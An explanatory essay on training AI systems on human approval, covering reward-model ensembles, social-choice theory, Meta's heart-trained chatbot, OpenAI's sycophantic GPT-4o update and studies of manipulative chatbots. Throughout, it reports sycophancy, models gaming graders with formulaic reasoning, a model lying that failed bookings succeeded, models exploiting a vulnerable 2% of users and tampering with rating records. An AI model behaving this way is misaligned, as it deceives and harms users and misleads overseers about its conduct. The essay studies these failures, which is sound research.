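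Early experiments were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, but in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of its preferences to imitate human disagreement. They used the five models' combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies. As the number of replies grew, the gold score did not decline when the combined score was the lowest of the five, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, but it did decline with a plain average and the mislabelled data. With reinforcement learning, preventing a decline also required a small penalty for straying from the original model.

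Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained on real human judgements. Ensembles of reward models beat single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text). But a chatbot trained with one of these ensembles put about half its answers in list form, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human data. Another model's summaries doubled in length, and a third model, trained for factual accuracy, learned to leave out numbers. All the reward models favoured these habits, so there was little disagreement between them to penalise.

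No analysis of the scores alone can expose a mistake that every judge makes. If three judges all give a reply 8, the reply may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all three may overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and conclude that telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as developers average more reward models from the same source, the trained model approaches the one they would get by training on the source's average reward model, including any bias in it.

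Ensembles still help against the errors that judges do not share. For errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Afrin and Shihab show that the score of the best of K options exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

where v measures the spread of the panel's average error, leaving aside any constant bias. If the errors follow bell curves, nine judges as correlated as Kohli's can choose among about 3.5 million options before this limit reaches the value it has for one judge choosing among 1,000. Nine independent judges could choose among 10²⁷.

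More complex ways of combining the scores have added little so far. In Afrin and Shihab's own test on school-level maths problems, a panel of five judges chose slightly better answers than single judges did, but no weighting rule clearly beat the plain average. However, the model supplying the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

A little outside evidence can help much more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve maths problems using the average verdict of four models, including itself. The verdicts kept getting more favourable after its accuracy began to fall, because it had found formulaic reasoning that most of the graders endorsed even when the answer was wrong. In a run with a single grader, supplying the correct answer in 1% of the evaluations largely prevented the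 decline in accuracy.

Nobody knows the true value of a person's welfare, but parts of it can be checked. The assistant's company could find out whether the tax form was correct and whether the mole was cancerous. Facts like these are more useful than another rating or similar signal, because ratings, smiles and return visits may all rise when the assistant flatters people, but flattery doesn't change the result of a medical test.

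### Totals, averages and Harsanyi's argument

Now suppose that each person has one trustworthy score, and three people score 8, 8 and 2. Their total is 18 and their average is 6. If the third person dies, the total falls to 16 but the average rises to 8. The company's average would rise in the same way if its unhappiest users left. Counting the missing person as a 0, much as Hibbard's rule about the dead would, gives an average of 5.3 and removes the reward for losing people.

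A total has the opposite fault, because the system can raise it by adding people with low scores. If it brings 100 people into existence who each score 0.5, the total rises from 18 to 68, while the average drops below 0.7. Whether these people should raise the total depends on the score at which a life becomes worth living, which satisfaction surveys don't measure. If that score were 2 instead of 0, and scores were counted from that point, each new person would lower the total by 1.5.

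When the same people exist whatever the system does, the total and the average rank outcomes in the same order. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up individual valuations in such cases. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, values a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. It follows that society's valuation must be a weighted sum of individual ones.

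A coin toss shows why. Suppose heads gives Ana 8 and Ben 2, and tails gives Ana 2 and Ben 8. Each can expect 5 on average, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5, and society must be indifferent too. Society values the toss halfway between its two outcomes. If it treats Ana and Ben impartially, those outcomes are equally good, so each outcome is as good as the toss and therefore as good as both people having 5, which means that only the total matters, not how it is divided.

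Many people reject that conclusion because they think 5 and 5 is better than 8 and 2. It also conflicts with Hibbard's wish to give unhappiness extra weight. The economist Peter Diamond disputed one of the assumptions in 1967, arguing that society can reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving Ana the 8, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance.

Harsanyi's argument also does not justify adding up raw survey answers, even if everyone used the scale the same way. His numbers describe how people choose between gambles, and someone who reports satisfaction from 0 to 10 may well prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 8 or 2, although both average 5.

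### Combining rankings

Companies often have only rankings to work with, such as people's choices between pairs of replies. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two; and no single person's preferences may always prevail.

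Suppose Ana prefers a frank assistant to a funny one and a funny one to a formal one. Ben's order is funny, formal, frank, and Cara's is formal, frank, funny. Two of the three prefer frank to funny, two prefer funny to formal, and two prefer formal to frank, so majority voting produces a cycle with no overall winner. A reward model has to give each style a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. If it were trained on equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Cara, the best fit would give all three styles the same score. The model would then predict an even split on every pair, although people actually divide two to one.

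In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers Arrow's theorem a manageable problem for AI. The problem arises partly because rankings don't allow one person's gain to be compared with another's loss, and an AI system might have information that does. Satisfaction scores could provide that information, at least for large groups. But a reward model trained only on choices between replies still has the problem, because those choices don't record how much each person cares.

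### Who will exist?

Eckersley worries more about decisions that affect who will exist. For instance, a system that allocates medical resources influences how long people live and how many children they have. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has some consequence that most people find unacceptable.

Maximising the total leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any population of very happy people. Maximising the average has a worse consequence, which is that adding a tortured person can be better than adding many happy people. If 100 people are at 9, adding 1,000 people at 8 lowers the average to 8.1, but adding one tortured person at −10 lowers it only to 8.8. Rankings that avoid both results have other faults, such as placing a less happy and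 less equal population above a happier, more equal one.

The simplest of the theorems that Eckersley presents involves four judgements, which these populations illustrate:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 9 |
| B | The same 100 people at 10, and a million others at 0.1 |
| C | 1,000,100 people, all at 0.2 |
| D | 1,000,100 people, all at 0.3 |

B seems at least as good as A, since the people in A are better off in B and the added people have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and has both a higher total and a higher average. D is better than C, because everyone is better off. If so, D is better than A. Yet most people think that 100 excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would make A at least as good as D.

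An objective that gives every population a number must violate at least one of these judgements. The total ranks D above A (300,030 to 900), and the average ranks B far below A (about 0.1 to 9). Eckersley points out that learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because the learned function still produces a single number and the people giving feedback hold the conflicting judgements themselves.

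A compromise between total and average satisfaction is unstable as the population changes. If designers chose weights that gave both equal influence in a world of eight billion people, the same weights would give the total a hundred times the influence of the average in a world of 800 billion.

Some philosophers would give up one of the judgements. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough reason to reject a theory. That position is reasonable in philosophy, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one such answer into a high-stakes system while ethicists and the public still disagree.

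### Objectives that leave some choices open

His alternative is an uncertain objective. In one version, the system may be unable to rank two outcomes, just as Sen's cautious rule cannot rank some pairs of lives. At least two of the four comparisons must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it.

In another version, the objective gives the probability that one outcome is better than another. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more. Such a system could act when one option was the most likely to be best by a clear margin, and otherwise ask a person.

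Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objective will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim may be too optimistic, because money and computing power are useful for nearly any objective, so an agent that was unsure of its own might still want to take them.

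Uncertainty also does little good if the system handles it in the usual way, by multiplying each theory's score for an option by the theory's probability and adding the results, because that produces a single number again. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have shown that as populations grow, this method increasingly favours the total view and views close to it, even for someone who thinks those views are probably wrong. If the total view has a probability of only 1% and the average view 99%, and their units are treated as equal, D scores about 3,000 and A about 18. Eckersley's rule of picking the option most likely to be best would choose A, but only because it ignores how much is at stake on each theory.

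Leaving outcomes unranked can also allow a series of permissible steps to make someone worse off. Suppose a man scores 7 for health and 3 for friendship. Sen's rule does not rank this against 3 for health and 7 for friendship, so the system may move him there. The rule does not rank that second outcome against 6 for health and 3 for friendship either, so the system may move him again, leaving him with worse health than at the start and no more friendship. Designers can prevent this by having the system record the options it has passed up and reject anything worse than one of them. Having the system wait when it cannot rank the options does not avoid every hard choice, though. If a hospital's system cannot rank two patients who need the last bed, waiting leaves both without one.

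## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval?

When companies trained chatbots partly on their users' approval, approval rose, but the chatbots also became more flattering or less helpful. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern using a large reward model in place of people. Meta and OpenAI have since run the experiment on the public, and other researchers have compared how much people like an agreeable chatbot with how it affects them.

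### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were a better sign that new users would stay. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

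The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, each scored by its own reward model. The optimisation was fairly gentle, because the chatbot wrote four replies at a time, learned from the best one and was penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Meta then assigned users to the three versions at random and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

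| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

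Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The difference between scores is more useful, because a formula can convert it into a prediction about people's choices. The first version scored 0.25 points higher than the third, so the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the first version's reply about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, though a user might not notice it in a single conversation.

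The tone changed most visibly. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and both of the versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also tried to end conversations. One reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting. The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

The chatbot's goodbyes came from a pattern in its training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. This is an example of causal Goodhart, as is the assistant that prompts its users for thanks.

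But the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. In a million messages, the third version would say "bye" in about 21,000 more messages than the first and receive about 280 more hearts. Even if saying "bye" itself doubled a message's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of those 280. The warmer tone probably accounts for most of the rest, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

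### Why a correlation of 0.95 was not enough

The reward model predicted users' reactions accurately before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Han and colleagues had used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes those versions produced in how often real users reacted with a heart.

But nobody had trained those ten versions to collect hearts. Some were presumably more pleasant or useful than others, and users responded accordingly, but their training had not rewarded saying goodbye early. Optimising the score produced a kind of chatbot that the test had not included.

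Even so, the predictions were fairly good. The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but it overestimated the increase. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by about 18% in the second version and 33% in the third, while the actual heart rate rose by 9.7% and 28%.

The more serious gap was between hearts and the quality of the replies, which the correlation of 0.95 did not measure. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, and even a perfect predictor of hearts would have done so, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Using it this way is much safer than training on it.

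### Why Meta stopped short of training on such signals directly

A later Meta project was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict five signals: whether the user continues within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They judged models of these signals unsuitable as direct objectives for reinforcement learning because the trained chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

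Users seldom give a clarifying question a thumbs-up, waiting instead for the final answer, so the signal favours a long answer over a useful question. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. This bias caused Meta AI's goodbyes. If romantic role-play gets a different share of positive reactions than image requests do, a reward model can learn to recognise the topic instead of judging the reply. A user's reaction may also reflect how the conversation was going before the latest message.

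Meta still used two of the signals, the predicted chances that a user would continue the conversation and would give a thumbs-up, in rejection sampling. This is best-of-n sampling followed by training the next version to imitate the winning replies that are good enough. The main score comes from trained annotators' comparisons. The two signals only help to rank replies that a model has already written, which limits the damage.

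Direct optimisation was also unsafe when it relied on annotators' judgements. When Nie and colleagues compared version 12 with its predecessor, their reward model scored the new version higher on 70.7% of prompts from users' conversations but only 43.7% of prompts from internal ones. In a live test, usage among active users then fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted the reward model. It now treats a large gap between the two percentages as a warning and tries to keep a new version's win rate below 65%.

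The project measured its success by engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Its best versions raised regularity of use by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. Engagement is another proxy for satisfaction. The case against hearts and thumbs was that they are easy to exploit, and it didn't address the risk that people might use a chatbot more than is good for them.

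### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts warrant. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public explanations.

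OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes behind an update that made its model sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

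Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

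OpenAI's staff, like the assistant's imaginary product team, could undo a flattering update. They did so only after release, because they had treated users' approval as a reason to overrule the people who had noticed the problem. Human oversight is a weak safeguard if the overseers judge the system by the same score it is trained to raise.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data specifically, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no figures and called its account an early assessment. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it varied one weight and held the rest of the training fixed.

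### Do people like what is good for them?

A company might reply that a friendlier chatbot is a better one. To test that, researchers have to measure something about people's lives as well as their approval of the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

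Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) described two such experiments in a preprint of the same title. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most human judges had blamed the person they were playing. They then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Both groups gave their answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

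| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on these quality ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

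The first experiment is the clearer case of harm because outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the second, nobody checked who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Both experiments measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not what they did. The comparison chatbot also tended to disagree, which may explain part of the difference.

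Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with two of these limits by using a neutral chatbot for comparison and following people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o but had different instructions.

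People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. Yet their emotional well-being was no better, and they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, reporting 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

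The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. Its meaning is also unclear. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and did not feel significantly less understood by them. Perhaps their friendships were as good as before but seemed worse compared with a chatbot that always made them feel understood. The chatbot would then have raised the standard by which people judge their friends, which would resemble the moving scales that Prati and Senik describe.

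Either way, the assistant's satisfaction score would not reflect the loss, because it would cover the pleasant conversations with the chatbot but not the slightly disappointing ones with friends. The trial also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan, announced after it withdrew its update, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Longer-term ratings may help with flattery that people tire of, but after three weeks participants in the trial still rated the sycophantic chatbot above the neutral one.

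In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People can evidently tell these qualities apart when asked, but a single overall rating combines them.

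### Ratings when the harm goes unnoticed

These experiments put people in situations that researchers had designed, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, or that the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076%.

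A separate sample contained over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations in this sample with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

In cases where something had visibly gone wrong, users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI validated, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had sent messages the AI wrote for them, or otherwise acted on its advice, and then said they regretted it gave ratings far below average. Ratings seem to reflect harm that the user notices before rating, but not the harm of believing something false. The user with the changing mole is still mistaken when he gives his 10, so his rating misses the harm too.

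These results warrant caution. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a franker answer. People who want validation may also rate generously whatever answer they get. A language model classified the conversations, though it agreed with human labels to within one level of severity more than 95% of the time.

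Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into it, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly had little effect on how common disempowering replies were. So a reward model built for broader aims seems not to have the strong bias of raw thumbs-up data, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

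Commercial influence can be just as hard to detect from ratings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book under one of five conditions, some of which involved commercial persuasion by a chatbot. Their confidence that the book suited them was high in every condition, with no significant differences. The books may have suited them equally well, but a company relying on this rating could not have told whether its chatbot was advising customers or selling to them.

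### What users know that models do not

User feedback still has value. Users know what they were trying to do, and they often find out whether an answer worked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much this knowledge adds. They asked two language models to improve 1,000 replies that users had objected to in real conversations, with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

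The test itself produces part of this gain, since a model that has read a complaint is bound to be better at addressing it. A third model graded the answers, and it agreed only weakly with human graders on these real conversations. The researchers therefore ran a more controlled test in which they spoiled good answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They knew exactly what was wrong with each answer, and the automatic grader agreed well with people. Simulated user feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

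Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the real cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which version was better. It chose the corrected version in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A company that replaced its users' feedback with AI judges would lose information that the judges can't supply, and might not notice.

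The researchers in this study discarded praise and kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which were about half of all complaints. OpenAI similarly says in its account of the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A specific complaint points to a fault that someone can check, while a heart may mean that the answer was right, the answer was kind, or the conversation was over. Complaints are also biased, since people object to justified refusals and unwelcome truths. Still, fixing the faults that users report seems much safer than training a chatbot to win their praise.

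Approval and benefit can also rise together. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup led to a lasting fall in distress. Users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for a control group whose app only gave them surveys. A company choosing between those two products by their ratings would have chosen the one that helped. It would be harder to choose this way between the chatbot and one that simply told people their former partners were to blame.

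## Could a system raise the score by changing people or falsifying the readings?

An assistant can raise a user's rating from 7 to 9 by making his life better, for instance by finding a tax refund he had missed. It can also change what he wants, believes or feels, so that he gives a 9 to service he used to rate 7. This is *preference influence*, which includes honest teaching as well as flattery. Or the assistant can interfere with how the company collects, computes or stores the ratings, so that the records show a 9 whatever the user thinks. This is *tampering*. The average rises by the same amount in all three cases, so an optimiser will use whichever method is easiest, and improving people's lives is often hard.

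### When changing people pays

Most models of how a machine should serve a person assume that the person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how he scores the system's actions, and those actions can change his state of mind.

Their main example is Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. One showing turns him into a believer, and he goes back to normal if the system stops. Bob scores a showing at −100 while he is his ordinary self and at +100 once he believes. Doing nothing scores 0. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him the content at every one of H steps earns

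−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Over two steps this only matches doing nothing, but over three steps it is 100 ahead, and over ten steps 800 ahead. Nobody has falsified anything, because Bob really is satisfied from the second showing onwards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for people whose preferences can switch from one set to another but not back. If the average score per step after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch, because any score lost at first matters less the further ahead it plans.

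Having the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead would take the later distrust into account. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce clickbait but make a case like Bob's worse.

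AI systems can already change people's minds to some degree. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. It also cites one in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Most people would welcome this second change, which is the reverse of Bob's case.

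### Whose preferences should do the scoring?

One possible repair is to specify which version of Bob gives the scores. Three showings in a row are worth −300 by his initial preferences, +100 by his preferences at each moment and +300 by his final ones. Final preferences are the worst choice here, because even a single showing then has a positive value.

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him the content and draw him back in if he loses interest. This scoring can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there anyway.

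Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose preferences score the system's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It turns Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It entrenches old preferences and makes Derek miserable |
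| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It cannot aim at improving on them, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | It often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It picks clickbait and limits what the system can do |
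| Privileged reward | A set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may favour inaction | It often allows nothing except inaction |

The last objective resembles Sen's cautious rule, applied to the different people Bob might become. It permits only influence that none of them would object to. In Bob's case, the system must do nothing, because his ordinary self objects to every showing.

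A better formula would not solve this problem. Suppose the system gives a boy piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves. Every number could be the same as in Bob's example, yet most people would approve of this influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out more generally that a system that satisfies the preferences people express may be respecting them or shaping what they want. A company could exploit this by gradually moving its users towards wants that are profitable to satisfy, which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering". To tell these cases apart, designers need to know how a preference changed, which a satisfaction score does not show. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow changes that come from deliberation, and may sometimes ignore others.

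Tomašev and colleagues show how old preferences could become entrenched across a society. In their model, people's values move towards whatever suits present conditions at a rate w, and towards their assistant's picture of those values at a rate α. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and social influence and random changes are left out, the equations imply that people's values trail behind conditions by

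(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. They also keep trusting the assistant, because in the model, trust depends on how well the assistant's picture of the user matches the user, even if both are out of date. The model makes the disputable assumption that some set of values is best for given conditions. Its results come from algebra and simulation, with no data on real users.

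Carroll and colleagues don't argue against building assistants. They point out that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of which self should count. Teachers and therapists even set out to change people, and we mostly trust them to do it. This is a good defence of an assistant that behaves like a decent teacher. But a teacher has limited power over a pupil, and doesn't search through every possible way of changing him for the one that wins the most approval. The defence supports building systems that help people within accepted limits much more than it supports maximising any of the eight objectives.

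### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model rewarded for users' approval would discover harmful ways to influence them by itself. The experiment used simulated users because one on real users would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle.

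The experiments used four settings. In one, users confided a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them to give in because they rated those replies higher. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed without their seeing it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of travelling. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. On political questions, it learned to agree with users' views, even extreme ones. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

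In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad replies. The researchers then changed the personal-problems setting so that only some users did. Even when 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice. For an assistant with ten million users, 2% is 200,000 people, who would barely affect the company's averages. The background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

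The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the setting with personal problems, but it raised the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

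Simulated users may be easier to win over than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call their own advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval can produce harmful replies when some users reward them. Evidence from Meta's and OpenAI's real users shows milder effects in the same direction.

In the most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings, with half the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the susceptible users than the others. This difference tended to be smaller in larger models when users brought personal problems (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but greater when users wanted advice (+0.81) or asked about politics (+0.72).

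The researchers traced much of the reversal to cues in the set-up. In the setting with personal problems, the instructions described the model as a therapist, and larger models seem to have responded with more caution. In the advice setting, the model could recognise susceptible users only by how eagerly they sought validation, and larger models were better at noticing and exploiting this. When the researchers added the therapist role to the advice setting, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. Two medium-sized models without safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest models that had it, so size alone did not protect users.

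Models could also score well without harmful influence. Asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice settings, and several larger models earned high rewards with little harm. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares a few replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces replies the model already tends to give. Williams and colleagues had picked the extremes from 160 conversations at a time, which lets a rare harmful reply shape the training if it scores well. Searching harder for replies that win approval may therefore weaken the protection that safety training gives. Companies would find it hard to predict how a model will behave after training on approval, because its behaviour beforehand was a poor guide. All 11 models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the correlations with size may not extend to those.

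### When people adopt the score as their own aim

People can also change themselves to suit a score, without a system trying to make them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when someone with rich and rather vague aims adopts a simple metric and begins to pursue that instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier, and a year later be pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

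A satisfaction score could capture people in the same way. Suppose the assistant shows a woman her weekly score, and she starts arranging her life to protect it. She sees less of a friend who is going through a bad divorce and puts off a hard conversation with her son. Her score will now match her own view of her life more closely, because she has begun to judge her life by the score. A company that checked its measure against its users' opinions would take the closer match as evidence that the measure was accurate.

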